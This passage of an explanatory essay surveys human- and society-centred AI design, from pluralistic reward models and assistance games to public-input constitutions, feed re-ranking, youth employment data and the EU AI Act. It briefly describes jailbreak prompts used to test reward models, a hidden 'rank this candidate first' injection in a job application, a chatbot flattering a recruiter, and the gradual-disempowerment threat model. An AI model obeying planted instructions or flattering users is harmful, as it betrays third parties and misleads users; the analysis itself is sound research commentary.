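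Their remedy is a reward model that estimates a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score. A wide range is a sign to the developer that people disagree, or that they were judging by different standards. They tested this on a dataset in which half of the comparisons favoured the more helpful answer and half the less harmful one, without telling the model which standard applied to each comparison. They then used prompts designed to trick a chatbot into producing something harmful. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer above the safe one 25% of the time. A model that scored each answer by the bottom of its range did so 13% of the time, and was only slightly worse at recognising helpful answers to harmless questions.

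Judging an answer by the bottom of the range works like a veto, since an answer that some people strongly dislike can't win. This is a good way to exclude instructions for making a weapon, but it could also exclude information about the Pell Grant if well-off users find it more than a little annoying. A developer can use the method to see where people disagree, but somebody must still decide what to do about the disagreement.

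### One machine and several people

In an assistance game with one person, the machine and the person have the same goal, so the person has good reason to teach it honestly. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies the case where the machine serves several people, each with a private reward function. The machine tries to maximise some combination of these functions, such as their sum. Each person still wants the best result for themselves, so they may benefit from misleading the machine.

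They looked at games in which people first do some of the work while the machine watches and learns. A person's total benefit is then

*U* = *α* × (value to her of her own work) + (1 − *α*) × (value to her of what the machine does next),

where *α* is the weight of the first stage. Suppose a food pantry's manager allocates some donations herself before an algorithm takes over. If she allocates them as she really thinks best, her own work is worth 10 to her and the algorithm's later work 5. If she exaggerates her pantry's needs, her own allocations are worse, at 6, but the algorithm learns to favour her and its work is worth 8. Exaggerating pays if

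6*α* + 8(1 − *α*) > 10*α* + 5(1 − *α*),

which is true when *α* is below 3/7, or about 43%. So people have less reason to mislead a machine when their demonstrations matter to them in their own right.

When the demonstrations hardly matter, the game is much like an ordinary election, and the philosopher Allan Gibbard's 1973 theorem applies. Unless chance plays a part, a system can give everyone a strategy that is best whatever the others do only if it allows just two outcomes or lets one person decide. A later paper, *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020), describes a method that avoids this limit when people do enough of the work first. Honesty is then everyone's best strategy, even when there are more than two outcomes and no one person decides.

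Lee and colleagues think the danger is slight in practice. They argue that because each participant's model votes on many donations that nobody can foresee, it is almost impossible to work out which lie would help, though they want someone to test this. They are probably right about 23 volunteers at a charity. An organised group could more easily flood a chatbot company with ratings on a single political topic, because its members would know exactly which answer they want.

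### Trials with larger groups

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans which principles a chatbot should follow. Participants could vote on one another's proposals or add new ones, and they contributed 1,127 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes.

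The software sorted participants into two groups by how they voted, then favoured statements that both groups supported by multiplying the groups' levels of agreement. If 70% of each group agrees with a statement, the score is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. If 95% of one group and 45% of the other agree, the score is 0.43, although average support is the same. This method protects a minority from principles it dislikes, but it also removes principles that matter greatly to one side.

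The researchers trained one model on the public's principles and another on Anthropic's own. The two sets of principles overlapped by about half. The model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias on nine measures and did equally well on language and mathematics tests, so the public's principles were usable and caused no obvious loss of ability. But the researchers still had considerable influence over the result, because they chose who took part, removed some statements and turned the rest into training instructions.

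Google DeepMind's "Habermas Machine", named after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, is a system for finding a statement that a group can agree on. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested it with more than 5,000 people in Britain, mostly in groups of about five. Participants wrote down their opinions on a public question. A language model drafted several group statements, and a second model predicted how each participant would rank them. The system then picked a winner using a voting rule that compares the statements in pairs. Participants criticised the winning draft, and the system revised it.

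Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and the groups were less divided afterwards. The preference was modest, but a machine can serve thousands of groups at once. The experiment doesn't show that the agreement lasts, or that it would hold in a real decision where some participants would lose money or a job. A statement that everyone can accept may also be vague about the point in dispute.

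In 2025, OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people around the world to judge how its models should respond to contested requests. It compared their views with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, and found broad agreement. Where people disagreed with the document, OpenAI made some changes and held back others.

Another study from 2025, *Cultivating Pluralism in Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues), compared the preferences of 15,000 people in five countries with the answers of 21 language models, and found that the answers varied much less than the preferences. No voting rule can fix this, because if all the answers on offer are alike, people can't vote for the one they would have wanted. *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?* (2020) made a similar objection to systems like the charity's. It argues that adding up individual preferences isn't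 enough for democratic control, which presumably also requires a chance to say what the options should be.

### How developers rank the parties

There is no time to hold a vote while a chatbot is running, so AI companies decide in advance whose instructions count most. Anthropic did this in the constitution for Claude that it published in January 2026, and OpenAI does it in the Model Spec. Anthropic calls the businesses that build products with its models "operators", while OpenAI calls them "developers".

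| Party | Anthropic's constitution (January 2026) | OpenAI's Model Spec (late 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| The company that made the model | Claude trusts it most, but should refuse to do something clearly unethical for it | Sets basic rules that nobody else can override |
| A business that builds a product with the model | Claude treats it much like a reasonable employer | The model follows its instructions within OpenAI's rules |
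| The user | Claude helps within the limits that the business sets, but some protections stay in place whatever the business wants | The model follows the user's instructions unless they conflict with a higher level |
| Third parties | Their instructions carry no authority, but Claude should still care about their interests | Their instructions carry no authority by default, and rules against causing harm give them some protection |

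An applicant's position in this order can change with the product. If the employer sets up a chatbot to answer applicants' questions, the applicant is the user. The employer may forbid the chatbot to discuss individual decisions, but under Anthropic's constitution Claude should at least tell her that it can't help, so she can ask elsewhere. If the recruiter uses the same model to rank applications, the applicant becomes a third party. If her application contains the hidden instruction "rank this candidate first", the model should ignore it.

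That is sensible, because otherwise anyone could take control of a model by sending it a document. But the applicant then depends on the model to give her interests proper weight, and has no way to tell it when it has failed. Anthropic's order is also only rough, and Claude has to use judgement when, for example, a user wants help with something that would hurt a person outside the conversation. A ranking of parties determines who may give orders, but it gives much less guidance on how far the recruiter's convenience can outweigh an applicant's chance of a job.

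The companies write these documents themselves, though public views have influenced them somewhat, as with the Model Spec. Anthropic also added a principle on respect for disability rights from its public experiment to the principles for its 2024 model, Claude 3. In both cases the company decided which suggestions to accept.

### Consultation without power

Critics call participation that changes nothing important "participation-washing". In *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, Delgado, Yang and colleagues (2023) place projects on a scale from consulting people to letting them own the result. They found that projects tended towards consultation. Designers asked people about a system's features after someone else had decided what it was for and whether to build it.

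*Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor, 2025) extends the criticism to people whom participatory projects rarely approach. Secondary stakeholders, such as people whose writing or photographs end up in training data, influence AI but have no direct contract with an AI system. Ajmani and colleagues interviewed 12 people, divided equally between researchers, developers, activists and data workers. They proposed that meaningful participation has three steps, each of which depends on the ones before it. People need to know what is going on, have a real chance to refuse, and be able to influence the outcome.

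Many people never reach the first step. Someone who posted on a forum ten years ago may not know that a company has trained a model on the post, and so can't refuse. Ajmani and colleagues doubt that agreeing to general terms of service counts as consent. They also cite a review that found some projects treated participants' opinions as something to "fix". Twelve interviews can't establish how common these problems are, but the gap in consent is clear without a survey.

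One reply is that consultation can be useful even when it gives people no formal power. Lee and colleagues describe how Boston developed school scheduling software that was meant to reduce racial disparities. The designers overlooked things that mattered to families, the plan met strong opposition, and the city never adopted it. Earlier consultation might have revealed the problem, but it might equally have failed if officials had listened without changing the plan. *The Right to AI* (2025) warns that people tire of being consulted repeatedly with no visible result.

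Another reply is that full control by stakeholders isn't always right. Lee and colleagues recommend it when an organisation depends on people's trust and goodwill, as a charity depends on its volunteers. They see less need for it when everyone already accepts the goal, such as finding the shortest driving route. Participation also takes time, and poor people often have the least, so a process open to everyone may mostly reach people with free time. Some participants may also want to treat others unfairly. If most recruiters prefer applicants from their own universities, a vote among the recruiters won't protect applicants from other universities.

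These are good reasons to limit what a vote can decide, but they don't excuse a company that calls its work participatory while making every decision itself. A fair test is whether the participants could have stopped the project or changed its purpose. Chancellor wants designers to accept that it is sometimes best not to build the system, and *Power to the People?* (2022) notes that abstaining can be a form of participation. At 412 Food Rescue, stakeholders had real influence over the rule for allocating food, but the charity had already decided it wanted an algorithm.

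People sometimes gain more from power they already have than from being invited to take part. Ajmani and colleagues mention the Hollywood writers who went on strike over AI's threat to their jobs, and the Reddit moderators who closed more than 8,000 forums to the public in protest at the company's dealings with AI firms. Both groups could apply pressure by withholding work that a company needed. A rejected job applicant has no such work to withhold, so she would need someone to act for her, such as a campaign group or a regulator, or a legal right that the employer can't override.

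## Society-centred AI: effects on people taken together

Society-centred AI means judging a system by its effects on institutions, groups and the population as a whole, including harms that no single group would complain about. The standard is the general good, meaning what is good for people taken together, though one person's good can be weighed against another's in more than one way. A separate standard is necessary because a system can give every user what they ask for and still leave them all worse off than they could have been.

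### Two roads to work

Suppose all the drivers in a town use the same app to plan their journey to work. A ring road always takes 60 minutes. A road through the centre takes 60 minutes multiplied by the share of drivers on it, so 30 minutes if half of them use it and 60 if they all do. The app gives each driver the quickest route. The central road never takes longer than the ring road, so the app sends everyone there, and everyone spends 60 minutes.

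If the app sent half the drivers each way, those on the ring road would still take 60 minutes and the others would take 30, for an average of 45. With a share *x* of drivers on the central road, the average is

60(1 − *x*) + 60*x* × *x* = 60(1 − *x* + *x*²),

which is lowest when *x* is one half. The economist Arthur Pigou described this kind of problem in 1920. Each driver considers her own journey but ignores the delay she causes everyone behind her. At an even split, one more driver on the central road would save herself 30 minutes and cost the others 30 minutes between them. Beyond that point, she costs them more than she saves.

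Testing the original app with one driver at a time would reveal no problem, since nobody could get to work sooner by ignoring it. The better app would fail the same test, because drivers it sent to the ring road could save time by taking the central road instead, and they might switch to a rival app that let them. A toll on the central road would remove the incentive to switch roads. The app could also make drivers take turns, so that each averaged 45 minutes, but they would have to accept the ring road on their slow days.

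### Adding people up

A welfare function is a rule that turns how well each person does into one score for the whole group. The simplest adds everyone's results together. Another looks only at whoever does worst. The two rules judge the town's options differently:

| Plan | Average journey | Longest journey |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone on the central road | 60 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Half on each road | 45 minutes | 60 minutes |
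| Half on each road, with roadworks on the ring road | 50 minutes | 70 minutes |

Splitting the drivers is better by total travel time, but the two options are equal under the worst-off rule because somebody takes 60 minutes either way. If roadworks lengthen the ring-road trip to 70 minutes, the rules conflict. Splitting the drivers still saves ten minutes on average, but half of them take ten minutes longer than if everyone had used the central road. The developer has to choose between the rules, and more traffic data won't settle which one to use.

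The economist John Harsanyi made the best-known case for the sum in the 1950s. He imagined someone choosing for a group without knowing which member they would be, but with an equal chance of being anyone. In the roadworks example, that person would face a certain 60 minutes under one plan and an even chance of 30 or 70 under the other. If they wanted the best expected result, they would choose the second plan, which averages 50 minutes.

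Harsanyi also proved that a group's score must be a weighted sum of its members' scores if three conditions hold: each person's preferences between gambles obey the standard rules of rational choice, the group's preferences obey them too, and the group is indifferent between two options whenever all its members are. Treating people equally means giving them equal weights on a common scale. This requires knowing how much each outcome matters to each person, which the rankings used in most voting rules don't show.

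The main objection is that the sum ignores who gets what. Sending the same people round the ring road every day scores as well as having everyone take turns. This matters more in hiring. Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject one qualified applicant in ten. If their mistakes are unrelated, almost no qualified applicant will be rejected by all ten. If they all use the same program and it makes the same mistakes everywhere, all ten will reject the same tenth of qualified applicants. The total number of wrongful rejections and each employer's error rate are the same in both cases.

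The philosopher John Rawls argued that one person's gain can't make up for another's loss the way it could if both happened to the same person. Defenders of adding up gains and losses reply that the total should reflect what a loss means to the person, so that being shut out of every job counts for far more than ten rejections spread over ten people. That answers much of the objection in the hiring case. But once losses are measured on a common scale, the total is the same however they are distributed. One compromise gives extra weight to gains for people who are badly off, although somebody has to decide how much weight to give.

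### From users to institutions

Distribution is also the main concern of Wang and colleagues, whose "social-centered AI" covers organisations as well as society. They contrast it with human-centred AI as developers of language models usually practise it:

| | Human-centred practice | Social-centred AI |
|---|---|---|
| Level of analysis | Individuals | Organisations and society |
| Population | Direct users | Direct and indirect users |
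| Relationships studied | Between a person and an AI system | Among people, and between people and institutions |
| Methods | Tests with users, and fixes for bias, toxicity and false statements | Long observation of people at work or in class, participation, large-scale statistics |
| Time frame | Mostly short | Short and long |

They refuse to ask whether ChatGPT is good or bad for society overall, because a single verdict could hide opposite effects on different groups. One of their examples is cheating at university. OpenAI released ChatGPT without a way to detect its writing. Two months later it added a detector that caught 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human writing. If 20 out of 100 students had used ChatGPT for an essay, the detector would catch about five of them and wrongly flag about seven of the other 80. Early research suggests that such detectors often misclassify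 writing by people who aren't native English speakers. Students who are falsely accused may never have used ChatGPT, so user ratings wouldn't record the harm to them.

Wang and colleagues suggest releasing such systems first to groups they are likely to affect heavily, much as drug companies run trials, and having social scientists study what happens. They concede that the researchers would still choose whom to involve. Their evidence is three cases prominent in the press, which they chose because they involved harm, so it illustrates the kinds of effect a developer could miss but not how large those effects are. They also refuse to add up gains and losses, which is a problem for a university deciding whether to allow or ban ChatGPT, because it has to compare them.

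### Better stories, less variety

People who take ideas from the same chatbot may end up with similar ideas. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for young readers. They randomly assigned the writers to work alone, to have the option of one story idea from GPT-4, or to have the option of up to five. Another 600 people then rated the stories without knowing who had been offered help.

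Stories by writers who could request five AI ideas scored 8.1% higher for novelty and 9.0% higher for usefulness (roughly, how suitable and publishable they were) than stories written without AI. Writers who had done poorly on a separate creativity test gained most and caught up with the others. But AI ideas also made the stories more alike, raising a story's similarity to the rest of its group by 0.7 to 0.9 points on a scale from 0 to 100. That increase is about a tenth of the whole range of similarity scores among stories written without AI.

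Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, in which each writer does better by using AI but readers get a narrower choice of stories. It is milder than the dilemma on the roads because the individual stories improved. Nobody measured whether readers missed the variety.

How much variety is lost depends on how people use AI. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) cites research in which human essays added two to eight times as much variety to a collection as essays by GPT-4. People restore much of the difference when they work on the text themselves. In *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, Jo and Raghavan (2026) had 200 people write stories in one trial and 400 write a sales pitch for a camera in another. In each trial, half the participants had a chatbot, and half could earn a bonus for originality while the rest could earn one for technical quality.

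The chatbot's full drafts were strikingly similar, and many of its stories opened with the words "I woke up", but participants rarely submitted them unchanged. Chatbot users who could earn a bonus for originality kept less of the chatbot's text and produced more varied pitches than those rewarded for quality. In the smaller story trial, the difference was in the same direction but could have been due to chance. Like the toll on the central road, the bonus gives each person a reason to choose differently from others. However, people writing alone still produced more varied work, and the more original work was technically a little weaker. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) finds that closer interaction between person and AI, and more varied AI agents, also help preserve variety.

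Outside the laboratory, it is harder to say whether there has been a loss. *One Tool, One Taste?* (2026) describes a study of an art platform on which the average AI-assisted picture was less novel, but artists using AI made so many more pictures that they contributed more novel work in total. That is a gain in the number of novel works, but a visitor who sees a random selection may find the site duller. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) reports a similar conflict in science. Researchers who use AI publish 67% more papers and get about three times as many citations, but research done with AI covers a range of topics about 5% narrower. Scientists who adopt AI may differ from their colleagues in other ways, so AI may not explain all of the difference in their output.

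### Missing first jobs

Tests with users also miss people who never get the chance to become users, such as a graduate nobody hires. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) looked for such people in the records of ADP, an American payroll company. Their sample covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month, up to June 2026. They ranked occupations by how many tasks in each a language model could do or help with.

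Between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the rest. This left young people's employment in the exposed occupations 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest. The gap was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample grew by about 6%, so there is no sign of mass displacement. Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people use AI mainly to automate tasks.

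Brynjolfsson and colleagues stress that these figures don't establish AI as the cause. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and national surveys show a smaller gap. Iscenko and Millet (2026) had already rejected AI as the explanation for an earlier version of the finding.

The main rival explanation is remote work. Beginners are harder to supervise and teach from a distance, and the jobs most suited to remote work are largely the ones most exposed to AI. In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) studied 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. When they estimated the effects separately, a large increase in exposure to either remote work or AI predicted a fall of about five percentage points in the junior share of new hires by 2025. When they estimated them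 together, the remote-work effect remained, but the AI effect shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero. The economist Joshua Mask likewise found lower earnings among new workers in occupations suited to remote work, but no consistent harm from exposure to AI (reported in Temple University's *New Temple study suggests remote work not AI may be hurting young*, 2026).

Timing provides evidence for both explanations. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* points out that junior hiring began to decline in early 2022, before ChatGPT existed. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the gap was still widening in mid-2026 and persisted after they accounted for remote work. Remote work also doesn't obviously explain why the declines are concentrated where AI automates tasks. The two teams measured different things, and Lambert and Schindler's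 data stop in 2025. Both causes may have contributed. Forked Lightning suggests that remote work split junior jobs into routine tasks that a machine could take over.

Whatever the cause, no employer can solve this problem alone. A firm can save money by hiring experienced people whom other firms have trained, but if every firm does so, there will eventually be too few experienced people to hire. Lambert and Schindler think better management could largely solve the problem if remote work is the cause, but that more drastic policies would be needed if the cause is mainly AI.

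### Putting a social goal into a feed

A developer could also build a social goal into the system itself. In *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions* (2023), Jia, Lam and colleagues started with a political science measure of eight anti-democratic attitudes, including hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between parties. They turned each attitude into instructions for GPT-4 to rate social media posts. Its ratings correlated at 0.75 with those of trained people.

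A feed could subtract such a rating from its usual engagement score:

new score = engagement score − *λ* × number of anti-democratic attitudes expressed

In the earlier example, a political insult scored 0.28 and a photograph of a friend's garden 0.10. If the insult expresses four of the attitudes and *λ* is 0.05, its score falls to 0.08 and the photograph ranks first. The value of *λ* determines how much engagement the platform will give up for its social goal.

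Jia and colleagues tried a simpler version, which moved the offending posts down a prepared feed. Among 1,380 American Democrats and Republicans, this reduced hostility to the other party by 0.25 standard deviations compared with a feed ranked by engagement. The effect was the same size when GPT-4 rated the posts instead of people, in an experiment with 558 new participants.

The method also worked on people's own feeds. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, had 1,256 users of X install a browser extension before the 2024 American election. For a week, the extension moved posts expressing at least four of the attitudes down some people's feeds and added such posts to others', while control groups kept their usual feeds. People who saw fewer of these posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards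 the other party on a 100-degree scale, and those who saw more felt 2.5 degrees cooler. Piccardi and colleagues equate the size of each change with about three years of rising polarisation in the United States. They found no significant effect on time spent, likes or reposts.

This study, published in *Science* in 2025, is unusually good evidence for a society-centred design because it was a randomised experiment on real feeds. But the effects are small and uncertain. The true gain in warmth from seeing fewer such posts could be between about 0.2 and 4 degrees, and nobody knows whether it would last. The experiment also changed the feeds of only a small share of users, so it couldn't detect how people would change what they post if X re-ranked everyone's feed. People who post insults would lose much of their audience and might write differently or leave, which could matter more than the effect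 on any single reader.

### Gradual disempowerment

A much larger worry is that people could lose control of society through many small changes that each seem sensible at the time. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that this could happen without any AI system seizing power.

"Gradual Disempowerment" starts from the claim that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well today, for two reasons. People steer them on purpose, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. Institutions also depend on people, because businesses need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers. In the United States, about 60% of national output pays for labour, and household spending makes up around 70% of the economy.

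If AI could do nearly all this work better and more cheaply, institutions would no longer depend on people. People would also be less able to steer institutions deliberately, because a strike is no threat to an employer who can replace the strikers. Firms that insisted on human decisions would lose business to those that didn't. A government that got most of its revenue from taxes on AI companies would have less reason to represent its citizens, and those companies could use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion in their favour.

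In the milder version, people stay comfortable but have less and less influence over what the economy produces. In the severe one, AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy until they can't afford necessities, and humanity might die out. In Brynjolfsson's Turing Trap, the people who own the machines keep power, but Kulveit and colleagues think the owners could lose control too. This could happen even if every AI system always followed its user's instructions, as the app did for each driver, so making individual systems obedient wouldn't prevent it. Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for preventing it.

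Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that in this account technology drives events and people are bystanders. Every feedback loop in it makes matters worse, and society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. In his view, people interpret what is happening to them, organise, and provoke others to organise against them, so the path may branch or reverse. The expectation of very powerful AI could itself cause upheaval before the technology arrives, which he calls a social singularity.

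Kulveit and colleagues anticipate part of this objection, replying that people may fail to coordinate because the politics and culture they would use to resist are under the same pressures as the economy. Jedlička is right that a future without conflict is unlikely, but conflict doesn't guarantee that people would win. The outcome depends largely on timing, because people can put pressure on employers, as the Hollywood writers did, only while employers still need their work.

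Influence may also depend less on work than the argument requires. Pensioners do little paid work, but governments court their votes. However, pensioners have the support of workers who hope to retire one day, and they would lack that support in a society where almost nobody worked. The payroll figures suggest that employers still need people, but don't indicate how long this will last. The first steps of the argument are plausible, but the later ones rest on reasoning about conditions that nobody has observed.

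### Who may define the general good

Designing for society means that somebody has to decide what is good for it. A platform that ranks posts lower because they oppose cooperation between parties is taking sides in politics. A campaigner can argue that a deal with the other party would betray a just cause without being against democracy. The engineers who decide how to rank such posts, and the political scientists whose measure they use, are unelected.

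A designer who re-ranks a feed to reduce hostility overrides users' choices for other people's sake, as a speed limit does. This differs from paternalism, which overrides people's choices for their own good. Most people accept that drivers shouldn't be free to endanger others, but it is harder to say what gives a private company the authority to set the limit.

Jia and colleagues point out that feeds already encode values, but that doesn't give a company the right to choose new ones. They also found that participants didn't regard moving or removing posts as a threat to free speech. This is only mildly reassuring, because 74% of participants in the experiment on X reported no effect on their experience, and people who don't notice a change are unlikely to object to it.

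Another reply is to let each user decide, as those who installed the extension did. This settles the question of consent but loses much of the benefit. A driver who opts out of the app's split gets to work sooner but delays the others, and the angriest users are probably the least likely to install a filter. Jia and colleagues suggest that the public could help choose the values, and that a feed should reflect several values. The methods for combining stakeholders' views could help here, although a majority may still choose a rule that burdens a minority.

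An elected council that puts a toll on the central road has to defend the toll in public and can lose office over it. That is a reason to leave measures that burden some people for others' benefit to bodies that the burdened people can vote out or take to court. Speech needs more protection, because a government that could rank posts by their effect on social harmony would soon be tempted to hide its critics' posts. Courts should be able to overrule the government, and whoever ranks the posts should publish the criteria so that people know what they are objecting to.

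### Beyond people

The calculation for the two roads counts only drivers' time, so it leaves out residents who breathe the exhaust and any wildlife along the route. In its 2019 guidelines, the European Commission's Expert Group asks developers to treat the wider society, other sentient beings (those that can feel) and the environment as stakeholders throughout a system's life. The group doesn't explain how to weigh the interests of non-human stakeholders against those of people.

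Much environmental protection needs no such weighing, because people depend on clean air and a stable climate, and a welfare function that includes future generations will value these highly. Animals are harder to include. The philosopher Peter Singer and Yip Fai Tse argued in 2022 that AI ethics should consider animals for their own sake, and factory farming was among their concerns. A program that monitors hens could help a farmer treat sick birds early, or help him keep more birds in the same space. The farmer and his customers might be happy with either use. Hens can't take part in a design workshop, so somebody would have to represent their interests.

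Including animals when adding up welfare could completely change the result. If a hen's welfare counted for a hundredth of a person's, 100,000 hens on a farm would count as much as 1,000 people. Some people conclude that the farm should treat its hens better, while others doubt that welfare can be added up this way.

Some critics of anthropocentrism, the view that only humans matter in themselves, also want to protect rivers, forests and species for their own sake. A river has no experiences, so it has no welfare to add to the total. Protecting it for its own sake would require a different kind of rule, such as a limit on how much water a data centre may take that applies even if people would gain more by exceeding it.

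## How laws and standards turn "human-centric" into duties

A company can call its AI human-centric without taking on any legal obligation. The phrase gains force when legislators attach duties to it, because a rejected applicant can then complain and a regulator can check the complaint. Most governments have preferred guidelines. Smuha, in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689*, contrasts these governments with the European Union, which chose binding rules when it adopted its AI Act in 2024. The Union had also started with guidelines, so its texts show how a broad principle changes when lawyers turn it into duties.

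### The seven requirements of 2019

The European Commission's Expert Group set out seven requirements for trustworthy AI in its 2019 guidelines. Roughly sorted by whom they protect, they are:

- **Users:** human agency and oversight, so that people can make informed decisions about a system and step in when it goes wrong.
- **Affected persons:** privacy and data governance; diversity, non-discrimination and fairness.
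- **Both:** technical robustness and safety; transparency; accountability, which includes audits and a way to obtain redress.
- **Society:** societal and environmental well-being, which includes effects on democracy.

The first requirement combines human agency and human oversight, but a system can provide one without the other. *Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI* (Kowald, Scher et al., 2024) defines agency as people's control over the important parts of their own lives, and oversight as observing and interpreting what a system does and interfering in it. In hiring, the applicant's agency is at stake but the recruiter does the overseeing, so giving the recruiter a better override button doesn't by itself give the applicant any more control.

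Only one of the seven requirements is specifically about society, and it is easily dropped from the list. Kowald and colleagues reduce the list to six and treat societal and environmental well-being as a concern underlying the others. They point out that engineers have established measures for accuracy, while human-centred requirements also call for ethical, legal and cultural judgement. Well-being across a whole society is probably even harder to test.

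The guidelines have no legal force. Developers can assess their own work with an official checklist, but nobody can fine them for a poor result.

### What the AI Act requires

The EU AI Act's aims, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 1* page, include promoting "human-centric and trustworthy" AI, improving the internal market, supporting innovation, and ensuring a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights. The Act doesn't define "human-centric", and no fine depends on the word. The duties are in later articles, which mostly concern "high-risk" systems, such as those employers use to select staff or banks use to judge who can repay a loan. The Act calls whoever develops a system its "provider" and whoever puts it to use its "deployer".

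| Article | Main duty | Mainly protects | In force in October 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Nobody may sell or use AI that manipulates people into significantly harmful decisions | Users, and others whom those decisions harm | Yes, since February 2025 |
| 14 | Providers must design high-risk systems so that a person can understand, override and stop them | Affected persons, through the overseer | No |
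| 26 | Deployers must appoint competent overseers and tell people when a high-risk system helps to decide about them | Affected persons | No |
| 27 | Some deployers must assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before using it | Affected persons | No |
| 86 | Deployers must explain a harmful decision to an affected person who asks | Affected persons | On paper, but with doubtful effect |

Most of these duties protect affected persons, a clear departure from the tradition of designing for users. The Act gives society less protection. Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models must assess and reduce "systemic" risks, which include harm to society as a whole, but providers of hiring programs have no equivalent duty. For such programs, the Act leaves environmental sustainability and stakeholder participation in design largely to voluntary codes of conduct.

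The ban in Article 5 carries heavy fines but is narrow. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A system breaches the ban on manipulation only if it uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. It must also seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

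The chatbot that told the recruiter she was right to shout at her colleague probably doesn't violate the ban. It may have changed her decision about apologising, but a spoiled working relationship is hard to call significant harm, and the developer could say it didn't intend to manipulate her. The case for a violation would be much stronger if a chatbot deceived a lonely man into handing over his savings. The ban therefore covers the worst manipulation but leaves developers to decide how to handle ordinary flattery.

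### What applies now

The high-risk duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus on AI", came into force and postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include tools for recruitment, promotion and dismissal, according to Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices and lifts.

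According to the Omnibus, the delay was needed because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready, which would have made compliance unduly costly. Legal 500 notes that the new dates are fixed, whether or not the standards are finished. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) says she thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the Omnibus delayed those demands without fixing this.

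An exemption for older systems may matter more than the delay. A high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt unless its design changes significantly. The European Union applies the exemption to each type and model, so it also covers copies sold later. If a developer first sells a hiring program in November 2027, an employer could buy an unchanged copy in 2030, and neither would have to meet the high-risk duties. Public authorities lose the exemption in August 2030.

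Developers therefore have a reason to launch early and avoid major redesigns. The number of programs that stay exempt will depend partly on whether regulators treat retraining as a significant change, since developers may retrain a program often without changing its screens.

It is harder to tell when the right to an explanation begins. The Omnibus postponed three sections of the Act's third chapter, but this right is in the ninth, according to the European Commission's *Article 86* page. Formally, it has therefore applied since 2 August 2026. The *Enlightenment 4.0 Consumer manual* (2025), from Austria's social ministry (Sozialministerium), gave the same date before the Omnibus. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk are among those postponed, so an employer could argue that no hiring program is high-risk yet. The exemption for older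 systems strengthens that argument because it is worded to cover the whole Act except the bans.

Some rules already apply. People must be told when they are dealing with an AI system, such as a chatbot that answers applicants' questions. Employers may not use AI to read emotions at work, with narrow exceptions for medical and safety reasons, and the Commission's guidance extends this ban to job interviews. From 2 December 2026, the Act will also ban systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent or produce child sexual abuse material.

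The Omnibus weakened one duty already in force. Organisations previously had to ensure that staff who work with AI understood it well enough. They must now take measures to support that understanding, but needn't guarantee any particular level.

### One hiring program under the Act

Suppose a supermarket chain buys a newly designed hiring program in 2028, when the high-risk duties apply. The program ranks 300 applicants for a manager's job, and the recruiter reads the top 50 applications.

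The recruiter gets instructions that explain the program's limits, and the program is designed so that she can disregard or reverse its ranking. Her employer must give her the training, authority and support to oversee it. But the Act doesn't set a minimum time for each application or give her a right to refuse to use the program. She could argue that "support" includes enough time, but a regulator would have to agree.

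The Act gives the applicant ranked 212th more protection than a design team usually offers. The provider must examine its data for bias, and the employer must tell her that it is using a program to help make the decision. If she thinks the rejection harms her fundamental rights, she can ask for an explanation of the program's role and the main elements of the decision. She can also complain to the market surveillance authority.

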